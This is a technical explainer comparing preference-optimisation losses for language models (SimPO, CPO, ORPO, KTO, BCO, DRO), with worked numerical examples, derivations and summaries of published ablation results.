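Without length normalisation, SimPO does worse than DPO and produces long, repetitive text. The running example, where the summed log-probabilities are −60 for the longer, chosen answer and −22 for the rejected one, suggests why. The policy would have to close a gap of 38 to rank the chosen answer first. When the chosen answer is the shorter one, its sum is usually already higher, so the pair has little influence on training. Pairs with long chosen answers therefore dominate, and the policy learns to make long answers more probable in general. Meng and colleagues measured this tendency as the rank correlation between an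 answer's length and its average log-probability, which was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with normalisation.

The margin matters less. With γ = 0, SimPO still beats DPO in both columns and loses only 1.2 points on Mistral-Instruct. As γ grows, the reward ranks more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rises and then falls. A large margin also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers, which Meng and colleagues suspect eventually damages the model.

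Length normalisation lifts DPO to 21.0% on Mistral-Base, within the noise of SimPO's 21.5%. SimPO's advantage there seems to come from the normalisation, with little effect from dropping the reference model. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowers DPO's score by five points. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since the Mistral-Base pairs have a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected answers for Mistral-Instruct are about equally long. This explains why normalisation doesn't help on Mistral-Instruct, but it doesn't obviously explain why the score falls.

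### Settings for SimPO

Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Two of their best values of γ lie outside this range, and they used a β of 10 with the ArmoRM labels. The last column shows γ/β, the margin per token.

| | β | γ | Learning rate | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 |
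| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 10 | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.30 |

The per-token margin varies almost sevenfold, so a value that works for one model can't simply be reused for another. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that training curves for different settings look alike even when the final models score very differently. These scores come from MT-Bench, an 80-question test that Meng and colleagues had found too noisy to separate the methods well.

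The learning rate also needs care, because SimPO's loss has no term that holds the policy near its starting point. After releasing their Llama-3 models, Meng and colleagues heard from users that the models had got worse at mathematics and general knowledge. To investigate, they retrained Llama-3-Instruct at lower learning rates. At 10⁻⁶ the model had a 53.7% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. At 5 × 10⁻⁷ its win rate was 44.6% and its GSM8K accuracy was 77.0%. The Gemma model showed no such trade-off. Its GSM8K accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 88.3% at all three learning rates tested, and Meng and colleagues do not know why the two model families differ.

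### CPO: a preference term and an SFT term

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed CPO for machine translation some months before SimPO. They wanted to avoid the memory and time that DPO spends on a reference model. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, its two terms cancel in DPO's loss. CPO uses what remains and adds an SFT term on the chosen answer:

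−log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)) − log π_θ(y_w|x).

Xu and colleagues also prove that the first part is, up to a constant, an upper bound on DPO's loss when the reference model is an ideal policy that already reproduces the preferred answers, rather than DPO's usual reference model. The SFT term keeps the policy close to the preferred answers, which the reference model does indirectly in DPO.

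CPO does not divide log-probabilities by length. With β = 0.1, the first part of its loss in the running example is −log σ(−3.8) = 3.822, a large value that mostly reflects the 30 extra tokens. This matters less in translation than in open-ended chat, because two translations of the same sentence tend to be about equally long.

Xu and colleagues collected three translations of each source sentence: one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they wanted to improve. Two automatic quality models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored all three, and the highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a preference pair. Training with CPO on about 22,000 such pairs raised ALMA's average KIWI-XXL score for translations out of English from 82.7 to 85.7. DPO lowered it to 82.1, and SFT on the preferred translations lowered it to 82.4.

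Xu and colleagues used the same models to choose the labels and score the results, so the gain might only have reflected those models' biases. To check, they asked four bilingual people to rate 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which model had produced which. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale of 0 to 6, which supports a real but modest improvement in one language direction. Removing either part of the loss made the results worse, and adding an SFT term to DPO improved its results considerably. CPO's lead over plain DPO may therefore come as much from the SFT term as from removing the reference model.

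### ORPO: preference training during SFT

ORPO also combines the two kinds of term, but it does so to merge SFT and preference training into one stage. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) starts from the observation that fine-tuning a small model only on the chosen answers from Anthropic-HH also made the rejected answers more probable. Learning to write like an assistant raises the probability of both good and bad assistant answers, and the SFT loss has no term that penalizes the bad ones.

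ORPO adds a penalty for it. Let p(y|x) be the exponential of the average log-probability per token, which is a typical token probability (the geometric mean) rather than the probability of the whole answer. The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p), and the loss is

SFT loss on y_w − λ · log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x)).

In the running example, p is 0.301 for the chosen answer and 0.333 for the rejected one. The log-odds are −0.842 and −0.695, their difference is −0.146, and the odds term is −log σ(−0.146) = 0.769. With λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, this term adds only 0.077 to an SFT loss of 1.2 per token. The loss is therefore still mostly SFT, with a small correction against the rejected answer.

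The odds have to be computed from the per-token average, because the probability of a whole 50-token answer is so close to zero that 1 − p is almost exactly 1, and the odds would practically equal the probability. With per-token values the two differ, and in the example the log-odds are 0.146 apart while the log-probabilities are only 0.1 apart. Hong and colleagues argue that this makes odds safer than probabilities during SFT, because a ratio of probabilities would have to become more extreme to lower the loss by the same amount, which could suppress too many tokens of the rejected answer before the model has learned the task.

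ORPO needs no separate SFT stage and only two forward passes per pair, while DPO needs four. Hong and colleagues compared the two methods on models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using a reward model to judge the responses. ORPO won 48.8%, 50.5% and 57.8% of the comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts, and 41.7%, 49.4% and 70.9% on Anthropic-HH. It did better relative to DPO as model size increased, but even the largest model was small.

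ORPO's results on bigger models are harder to interpret. Mistral-7B trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback had a win rate of 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2, without a length correction, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr-β, a DPO model on the same base. The difference is well within the error. For Llama-2-7B, the ORPO paper's own DPO baseline gave answers too poor to evaluate, probably more because of the baseline's settings than because of DPO itself. In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, ORPO scored below DPO in all four columns, even though they started it from an SFT model because that worked better than starting from the base model.

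The SFT term seems to protect mathematical ability. On Llama-3-Base, GSM8K accuracy was 46.3% before preference training, 50.0% after ORPO, 38.7% after DPO and 31.5% after SimPO. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM's labels, GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate dropped from 53.7% to 41.4%.

*RainbowPO* (2024) places ORPO close to CPO because neither uses a reference model and both have an SFT term. They differ only in that ORPO normalises by length and compares odds instead of probabilities.

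### A uniform reference model

CPO's derivation replaces the reference model with one that gives every answer the same probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO can be described the same way, and length normalisation makes this description more natural. A model that picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each token a log-probability of −10.8. Summed over the two answers in the running example, the log-probabilities are −541 and −216, which do not cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Averaged per token, they are both −10.8 and do cancel. SimPO is therefore the same as length-normalised DPO with this uniform model as the reference, plus a margin.

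Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, turn this reading into a derivation like DPO's. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises

average of r(x, y) + α · H(π),

where the entropy H(π), the average of −log π(y|x), measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different answers. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy, so rewarding entropy has the same effect as penalising distance from a uniform reference. The best policy is

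π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x),

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α log π*(y|x) + α log Z(x).

Without reference probabilities, Z(x) is the sum of exp(r(x, y)/α) over all answers. It still depends on the prompt, so it cancels only when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, as in DPO.

The derivation does not account for SimPO's length normalisation or margin, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions. Yet the ablations found these additions to be the most important part of the method. Normalisation even conflicts with the derivation, because an α that varied with an answer's length would multiply log Z(x) by a different factor for each answer, and the terms would no longer cancel. The theory does not guarantee stable training either. When Çağatan and Akgün applied maximum-entropy reinforcement learning to newly generated answers, it often over-optimised.

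SimPO still needs both answers to come from one prompt. Suppose a second prompt asks for a poem, and the average log-probability per token of every answer to it is 1 lower than in the running example. The chosen and rejected poems then have averages of −2.2 and −2.1, so the difference is still −0.1 and the loss is still 1.103. If the chosen poem is instead paired with the rejected answer to the original prompt, the averages are −2.2 and −1.1, and the loss rises to 2.765, although neither answer's quality has changed. Training would then raise the probability of the poem and lower the probability of the other answer mainly because poems are hard to predict.

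Dropping the reference model makes such cross-prompt comparisons worse in one respect. A log-ratio subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes much of the difference in predictability between prompts but leaves log Z(x). SimPO, ORPO and CPO use raw probabilities, so their scores include all of the difference in predictability, which only the subtraction within a pair removes. In ORPO, the subtraction removes it only approximately, because equal changes in log-probability do not produce exactly equal changes in log-odds.

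### Margins that vary between pairs

DPO can be seen as using a margin set by the reference model, while SimPO uses a constant one, but other choices are possible. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes SimPO and an earlier variant of DPO as cases of one general loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ₀), where methods differ in how they define the rewards and the margin.

*AlphaDPO* (2024) interpolates between SimPO and DPO. It uses a reference model to adapt the margin to each pair, and a parameter α controls how strongly the margin adapts. As α increased, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose steadily, while the win rate on Arena-Hard rose and then fell, so the best α depends on the benchmark. The log-probabilities of the chosen answers barely changed with α, whereas raising γ in SimPO lowers them.

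Liao and colleagues adapt the margin without a reference model. Their method, RMiPO, computes how much more probable an answer is with its prompt than without it:

PMI(y|x) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_θ(y).

This pointwise mutual information is low for stock phrases such as "That's a great question", which are probable after almost any prompt. If the chosen answer has a higher value than the rejected one, RMiPO reduces the margin, and reduces it more when the difference is larger. Otherwise it keeps the margin at its maximum, so that the pair continues to influence training. Liao and colleagues report better results than SimPO and DPO with 15 to 20% fewer training resources. Users still have to tune the smallest and largest margins.

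## KTO and BCO: single answers marked good or bad

KTO and BCO keep the reference model, which SimPO, ORPO and CPO drop. They also score each answer separately instead of subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so they need a baseline that separates high log-ratios from low ones. KTO's baseline estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall, and BCO's is the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad answers. Each method applies one baseline to many prompts, whereas a third method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network to predict a baseline for each prompt.

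### KTO's value function

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses. In this theory, people compare an outcome z with a reference point z0, and its value to them is

(z − z0)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 · (z0 − z)^0.88 for a loss.

The numbers 0.88 and 2.25 are medians from experiments with monetary gambles. With these numbers, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5, so a loss weighs more than an equal gain. A gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, less than twice that of $100, because people become less sensitive to changes further from the reference point.

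Ethayarajh and colleagues apply this idea to answers, with the log-ratio as the outcome. They replace the power function with σ, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Like the original, σ is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. The value of an answer is

λ_D · σ(β · (log-ratio − z0)) if its label is good, and
λ_U · σ(β · (z0 − log-ratio)) if its label is bad,

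where λ_D and λ_U are weights for desirable and undesirable answers. The loss is the weight minus the value, so it lies between 0 and λ_D or λ_U.

In the running example, let β be 0.1, the reference point z0 be 3, and both weights be 1. The good answer's log-ratio of +5 is 2 above the reference point, so its loss is 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.450. The bad answer's log-ratio of +2 is 1 below the reference point, so its loss is 1 − σ(0.1) = 0.475. With a reference point of zero, the bad answer's loss would be 0.550, as if the policy favoured it. The reference point corrects for training having raised the probability of both answers.

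Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of "human-aware losses", which subtract a reference point from an answer's reward and pass the result through a function that never decreases. They prove that DPO also belongs to this family, with the rejected answer's reward as its reference point. DPO therefore compares an answer with one other answer to the same prompt, while KTO uses a reference point that represents everything the policy might write.

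Before introducing KTO, the KTO paper compares two human-aware losses with two other methods on seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The human-aware losses did as well or better at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Four methods are too few to show that human-aware losses are better in general. One of the human-aware losses gave a more useful result. It was a simplified version of PPO that trained on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for each chosen answer and −1 for each rejected one, and it matched DPO on every model except the largest. This suggested that good and bad labels might be enough for training, given a suitable loss.

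### The reference point

By definition, z0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on the prompt in question. An exact value would be a good substitute for the missing second answer. Under the best policy, an answer's log-ratio is r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), and the KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the policy's own answers. Subtracting one from the other removes log Z(x):

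log-ratio − z0(x) = [r(x, y) − average reward of the policy's answers to x] / β.

In the toy case with rewards of 1 and 0, the KL divergence is 0.11, and subtracting it from the better answer's log-ratio of 0.38 leaves 0.27. This equals the answer's reward, 1, minus the policy's average reward, 0.73.

Calculating z0 exactly would require sampling many answers from the policy for every prompt, which is too slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the answers in a small batch of training data. They shift the answers by one place, so that prompt 1 gets answer 2, prompt 2 gets answer 3 and the last prompt gets answer 1. Then they average the log-ratios of these mismatched answers and replace a negative average with zero. If the log-ratios are 4, 2 and 3, z0 is 3 for the whole batch.

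The mismatch is deliberate because the recorded answer to a prompt is often in the data for being especially good or bad, which makes its log-ratio untypical. The log-ratio of an answer to an unrelated prompt shows how much more probable the policy has made this general kind of text. The estimate is biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, and is no longer specific to any one prompt.

Later papers differ in how they define z0. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) restate the definition with a separate z0 for each prompt, while *ToolRec* (2026) defines it as an average over the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues describe an estimate that pairs each prompt with all the other answers in the batch, which gives each prompt its own value, based only on unrelated answers.

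Training treats z0 as a constant and doesn't differentiate through it. A good label therefore always raises the probability of its answer and a bad label always lowers it, wherever z0 lies. The reference point affects only the size of the step. Writing d for the log-ratio minus z0, the gradient for a good answer is

−λ_D · β · σ(βd) · (1 − σ(βd)) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x),

and for a bad answer the sign changes and λ_U replaces λ_D. The product σ(βd) · (1 − σ(βd)) is at most 0.25, when d is zero, and falls towards zero on both sides.

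Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO makes the policy learn exactly what makes an answer good, because bluntly raising the probability of good answers also raises z0, so the loss doesn't fall. The loss does behave this way, but no gradient discourages the blunt increase. A rising z0 only changes how much each answer counts in later steps.

### A prompt where both answers score low

Suppose a second prompt also has a good and a bad answer, but both log-ratios are 6 lower than in the running example, at −1 and −4. This can happen when the policy has moved probability to answers that aren't in the data. The reference point is shared, so it stays at 3.

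| | Log-ratios | DPO loss | KTO loss, good answer | KTO loss, bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | +5 and +2 | 0.554 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| Both lowered by 6 | −1 and −4 | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.332 |

DPO's loss depends only on the gap of 3, so it doesn't change. KTO's loss rises for the good answer and falls for the bad one, although the policy separates them as well as before. To restore the original losses, z0 would have to be −3 for this prompt, but even the exact KL divergence is never negative. Using the exact KL divergence would cancel log Z(x), but not the part of the shift due to both recorded answers being worse than what the policy now writes.

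The shift affects training less than it affects the losses. The factor σ(βd) · (1 − σ(βd)) falls from 0.248 to 0.240 for the good answer and from 0.249 to 0.222 for the bad one. With a shift of 60 instead of 6, both factors would be about 0.003 or less, so the prompt would have almost no effect on KTO training, while DPO's weight would still be 0.426. Shifts of this size are plausible for long answers, since a change of 0.1 per token adds up to 60 over 600 tokens.

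Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in the same property. They prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes the answers' values if the reference point stays fixed, but changes no predicted comparison. Preferences alone therefore do not determine how much people value an answer. The researchers suggest this may explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with an AI judge. Single labels contain information about absolute quality that comparisons lack. But people also give more bad labels on prompts they grade harshly, and a shared reference point provides no way to distinguish harsh grading from poor answers.

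### Weights and settings

When one label is more common than the other, λ_D and λ_U compensate. With n_D good and n_U bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5.

For 1,000 good and 10,000 bad answers, one can leave λ_U at 1 and set λ_D between 10 and 15, which gives the good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones.

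This range comes from experiments, and the best ratio varies between datasets. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on unbalanced samples from three sets of human preferences, including Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant, while a ratio of 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters most.

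KTO's recommended weights conflict with prospect theory, the theory behind the method. In prospect theory, people give losses more than twice the weight of gains, but KTO usually works best when good answers count at least as much as bad ones. KTO also weights an answer by its label rather than by its side of the reference point z0, so a good answer below z0 still has the weight λ_D. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the preference for weighting good answers at least as heavily to the benchmarks, most of which reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text by the value function for monetary gambles. Prospect theory is therefore best read as the inspiration for KTO's loss, with the evidence for the loss coming from experiments.

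The learning rate affects the results more than any other setting. KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate. For models with about 8 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with DPO's usual 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the rate is too high, the log-ratios of both good and bad answers fall, but ideally only those of the bad answers should fall.

The default β is 0.1. The recommended value is smaller, down to 0.01, for a model that has already been trained on the same data, and larger, up to 0.5, when the reference model is already strong. The best reported settings ranged from 0.05 for Llama-3-8B after SFT to 0.5 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 0.25 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

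Estimating z0 takes an extra forward pass and at least two examples in each small batch. After SFT on the same good answers, the estimate quickly approaches zero, so developers can fix z0 at zero to save computation. If both weights are also set to 1, KTO's loss becomes the same as APO-Zero's.

### Which parts of KTO matter

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested variants of the loss by training Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are not corrected for length. All figures are percentages.

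| | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO with z0 = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with −log σ (concave value) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a linear value | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |

Removing the reference point lowers the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, and hardly changes the AlpacaEval result. Changing the shape of the loss matters much more. Replacing 1 − σ with −log σ, the function in DPO's loss, lowers the GSM8K and BBH scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points and brings KTO close to DPO on all three tests. A linear value function, which never flattens, ruins performance on BBH. On this model, KTO's advantage over DPO seems to come mainly from giving little weight to answers far from the reference point. But KTO did worse on TydiQA,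 a question-answering test in many languages, where it scored 31.2, compared with 36.6 for the −log σ variant and 36.5 for DPO.

The variant without a reference model assumes that the reference gives every answer the same probability, as in the derivation of CPO. The loss then compares an answer's log-probability with the average log-probability of the policy's own answers. It needs less memory than DPO or ORPO, and it beat ORPO on the three tests in the table. But it required a λ_D of 1.75, and changing this to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered the GSM8K and BBH scores by several points.

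Standard KTO is also sensitive to its weights. With equally many good and bad answers, lowering λ_D from 1 to 0.5 cut the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5. Even raising λ_D to 1.33, which is within the recommended range, cut the score to 45.4. The best β depends on the task. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 45.0 but left the BBH score almost unchanged at 51.8.

### Noisy and contradictory labels

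Ethayarajh and colleagues' main explanation for KTO's results is also based on the shape of the loss. They prove that an answer's contribution to the gradient approaches zero as its log-ratio moves far from the reference point in either direction. The table compares the weight of a good answer under KTO with its weight under −log σ, both at β = 0.1.

| Log-ratio minus z0 | Weight under 1 − σ (KTO) | Weight under −log σ |
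|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −20 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| +20 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| +60 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The two differ most on answers labeled good that the policy has made much less probable. Such a label may be a mistake, in which case KTO avoids fitting it. DPO gives a pair the most weight in the corresponding case, when the implicit rewards strongly contradict the preference.

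The same property can leave correct labels that are hard to learn with almost no weight in KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO may therefore underfit complex data, and they suggest lowering β and making more passes through the data. A lower β gives more weight to answers far from the reference point. At β = 0.01, an answer 60 below it has a weight of 0.229 instead of 0.002.

KTO also gives wrong labels as much weight as right ones at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and every answer has the maximum weight of 0.25. A wrong label loses weight only after the rest of the data has moved the policy away from it. This limits the effect of scattered mistakes but not of systematic ones, such as a labeller always approving of flattery.

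A second theorem concerns conflicting preferences. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and a share p > 0.5 of the preferences favours A. DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), which is about 58 when p = 0.6 and β = 0.1. If the reference model makes B 100 times as likely as A, DPO's best policy still makes B more likely, even though the majority prefers A. KTO, with equal weights, always takes a step towards A.

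Whether this counts against DPO is debatable. The penalty for leaving the reference model is supposed to outweigh a weak preference, and a small difference in length can produce a ratio of 100 when log-probabilities are summed over whole answers. A drawback of KTO is that its loss on this data is lowest when A has all the probability, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it, so the best model under this loss doesn't reflect the size of the majority. Training steps towards A also become tiny if the two answers are far from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that always favouring the majority's choice conflicts with many theories of fairness.

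From these results they conclude that DPO should do better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO on other preference data. They believe most public datasets are noisy enough to explain KTO's success in their tests. This is plausible, but none of those tests varied the amount of noise, so it remains a conjecture.

### BCO: a classifier that bounds DPO's loss

In BCO, Jung and colleagues train a classifier to tell good answers from bad ones. The classifier's score is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. The standard loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy, which is −log σ(reward) for a good answer and −log σ(−reward) for a bad one.

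They prove that for a pair of answers this loss is always higher than DPO's. Let a be the reward of the chosen answer and b the negative of the rejected answer's reward, so that DPO's margin is a + b. The classifier's loss for the pair is

log[(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b))] = log[1 + e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)],

and DPO's loss is log[1 + e^(−(a + b))]. The classifier's loss has two extra terms, both positive. Pushing it down therefore also pushes down a ceiling on DPO's loss, and each of its terms needs only one answer.

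In the running example the rewards are 0.5 and 0.2. The cross-entropy is −log σ(0.5) − log σ(−0.2) = 1.272, while DPO's loss is 0.554. To bring the two losses closer, Jung and colleagues subtract a constant δ from every reward. DPO's loss doesn't change, because δ cancels in the difference between the rewards, and the cross-entropy remains an upper bound. The gap between the losses is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards, here 0.35. The cross-entropy then falls to −2 log σ(0.15) = 1.242.

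Without pairs, nobody can compute the midpoint for each prompt, so BCO uses one δ for all of them:

δ = (average reward of good answers + average reward of bad answers) / 2.

In practice, δ is a moving average over recent batches. On the prompt where both log-ratios are 6 lower, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.4, and a δ of 0.35 gives a loss of 1.330 instead of 1.242. The weights change more than KTO's do. Both answers start with a weight of 0.463, but after the shift the good answer has 0.611 and the bad one 0.321. BCO would then do more to raise the good answer than to lower the bad one.

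The bound is a reason to expect a classifier to learn preferences, but it doesn't make BCO equivalent to DPO. Even with the best δ, BCO's loss in the example is more than twice DPO's. The absolute gap shrinks as the margin grows, but at a margin of 3 the loss is 0.403 for BCO and 0.049 for DPO. Losses this far apart can lead to different policies, especially when the training data contains contradictions.

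Jung and colleagues first tested the shift, δ, on paired data, where good and bad answers have the same prompts. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as the judge. Plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO. Adding δ improved cross-entropy on both models and both datasets, and the shifted version beat DPO in two of the four model-dataset combinations. KTO gained only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic-HH.

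BCO's loss has the −log σ shape that did badly in KTO's ablation, so the two papers' results seem to conflict about which shape is better. But the large drops in KTO's ablation were on mathematics and reasoning, while Jung and colleagues measured win rates. The BCO experiments also put KTO at a disadvantage because they trained all methods with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and KTO usually needs a higher rate than DPO.

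Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, report that δ drifts towards the more common label when the data is unbalanced. This happens only when an implementation pools all the answers, because the formula for δ averages the good and bad groups separately. If good answers have an average reward of 0.5, bad ones average 0.2, and there are nine bad answers for every good one, pooling gives 0.23 instead of the 0.35 the formula gives. Ma and colleagues keep a separate moving average for each group.

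C-BPO adapts BCO to personal writing styles. It treats a user's past texts as good answers and other people's texts as bad ones. Many of the "bad" texts are acceptable to the user, because people share most of their standards. C-BPO therefore estimates this overlap and subtracts its effect from the loss on other people's texts.

### When good and bad answers come from different prompts

The bound on DPO's loss assumes that the good and bad answers come from the same population of prompts. Feedback on Jung and colleagues' hypothetical model, which writes well and codes badly, violates this assumption. Suppose 80% of the thumbs-up data is about writing and 20% about code, and the thumbs-down data is the reverse. A classifier could then lower its loss by learning to mark answers about code as bad.

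BCO counters this by multiplying the loss of each bad answer by p⁺(x)/p⁻(x), where p⁺(x) and p⁻(x) are the probabilities of prompt x in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Bad answers to writing prompts get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and those to coding prompts get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Writing prompts then account for 80% of the total weight on bad answers, which matches their share of the good answers.

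After the reweighting, the topic of a prompt no longer predicts the label, as in paired data. The cancellation within a pair is still missing, because every prompt shares one δ. The reweighting also has a drawback in this example, because the model's main weakness is code and the coding complaints now have one sixteenth of the weight of the writing complaints.

To estimate the ratio, Jung and colleagues train a second classifier that takes only the prompt as input and predicts whether it comes from the thumbs-up data. A small text-embedding model with 137 million parameters turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and eight logistic regressions predict the label from them. The weight is the predicted probability of thumbs-up divided by that of thumbs-down. This equals p⁺(x)/p⁻(x) only if both labels are equally common. With ten bad answers for every good one, the weights are ten times too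 small unless one corrects for the imbalance.

The method rests on a further assumption about the answers. Jung and colleagues imagine that behind every labelled answer there is a full record with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, of which the log shows only one answer. Their assumption amounts to

p⁺(y_w, y_l | x) = p⁻(y_w, y_l | x).

In words, the two datasets may contain different prompts, but for any given prompt, the underlying good and bad answers must have the same distribution in both datasets. Reweighting prompts can't correct a difference in the answers. If the thumbs-up data came from a new version of a model and the thumbs-down data from an old one, the policy could learn to recognise the version. The same could happen if people wrote the good answers and a model wrote the bad ones. Reweighting also fails for kinds of prompts that occur under only one label. For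 example, if nobody disliked a poem, there are no bad poems to give more weight to.

Jung and colleagues simulated user feedback with UltraFeedback, building each dataset from one language model's answers and counting only the highest helpfulness score as a thumbs-up. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers got a thumbs-up much less often on question-answering tasks than on chat-like instructions, so the good and bad answers came from different mixes of prompts. Across two base models and three datasets, BCO beat BCO without reweighting in all six cases. KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three datasets. Jung and colleagues later extended their tests to four base models.

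The table separates the two techniques for StableLM trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. The win rates are against those same answers.

| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 12.18% |
| With the shift δ | 13.75% |
| With reweighted prompts | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

Combining the two techniques gains 3.98 points, slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, 1.57 and 2.66. The combination's advantage over either technique alone, which Jung and colleagues stress, is therefore about what adding the two gains would give. The quality of the prompt classifier also matters, since BCO's win rate fell to 14.60% when one logistic regression replaced eight.

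BCO also beats KTO and its own version without reweighting when each bad answer is weighted by the entropy of the prompt classifier's prediction. This entropy is high for prompts that could come from either dataset and low for prompts that clearly belong to one. These weights don't make the two populations match, so some of BCO's benefit may come simply from giving less weight to prompts that reveal their label.

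### DRO: a value for each prompt

The derivation of DPO needs pairs only to cancel β log Z(x), the part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, propose to learn this term. Their method, DRO, trains a second network V(x) alongside the policy and minimises

½ · (r(x, y) − V(x) − β · log-ratio)².

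Here r(x, y) is the recorded feedback, either a score or 1 for good and 0 for bad. If the data covers every answer the reference model could give, the loss has exactly one minimum, where the policy is optimal and V(x) = β log Z(x).

In the running example, with rewards of 1 and 0, the best V for the prompt is 0.15, and the two errors are +0.35 and −0.35. When both log-ratios fall by 6, the best V rises to 0.75 and the errors stay the same. The learned value V therefore cancels a shift that KTO and BCO cannot.

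KTO and DRO also differ in the toy case with two prompts, where the answers to the first have true rewards of 1 and 0 and the answers to the second have true rewards of 3 and 2. If people click thumbs-up for any answer with a reward above 1.5, both answers to the first prompt are labeled bad and both answers to the second are labeled good. KTO would push the first two down and the other two up, although the labels don't distinguish between the two answers to either prompt. DRO can reach a loss of zero without changing the policy by setting V to 0 for the first prompt and 1 for the second.

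The method depends on how well V predicts. With one answer per prompt, a good label could mean that the answer is good or that answers to this prompt usually get good labels. V can distinguish these cases only by generalising from similar prompts. Richemond and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one if V is accurate. They also show that a single constant can replace V if the true value is the same for every prompt, and they argue that KTO implicitly assumes this within each batch.

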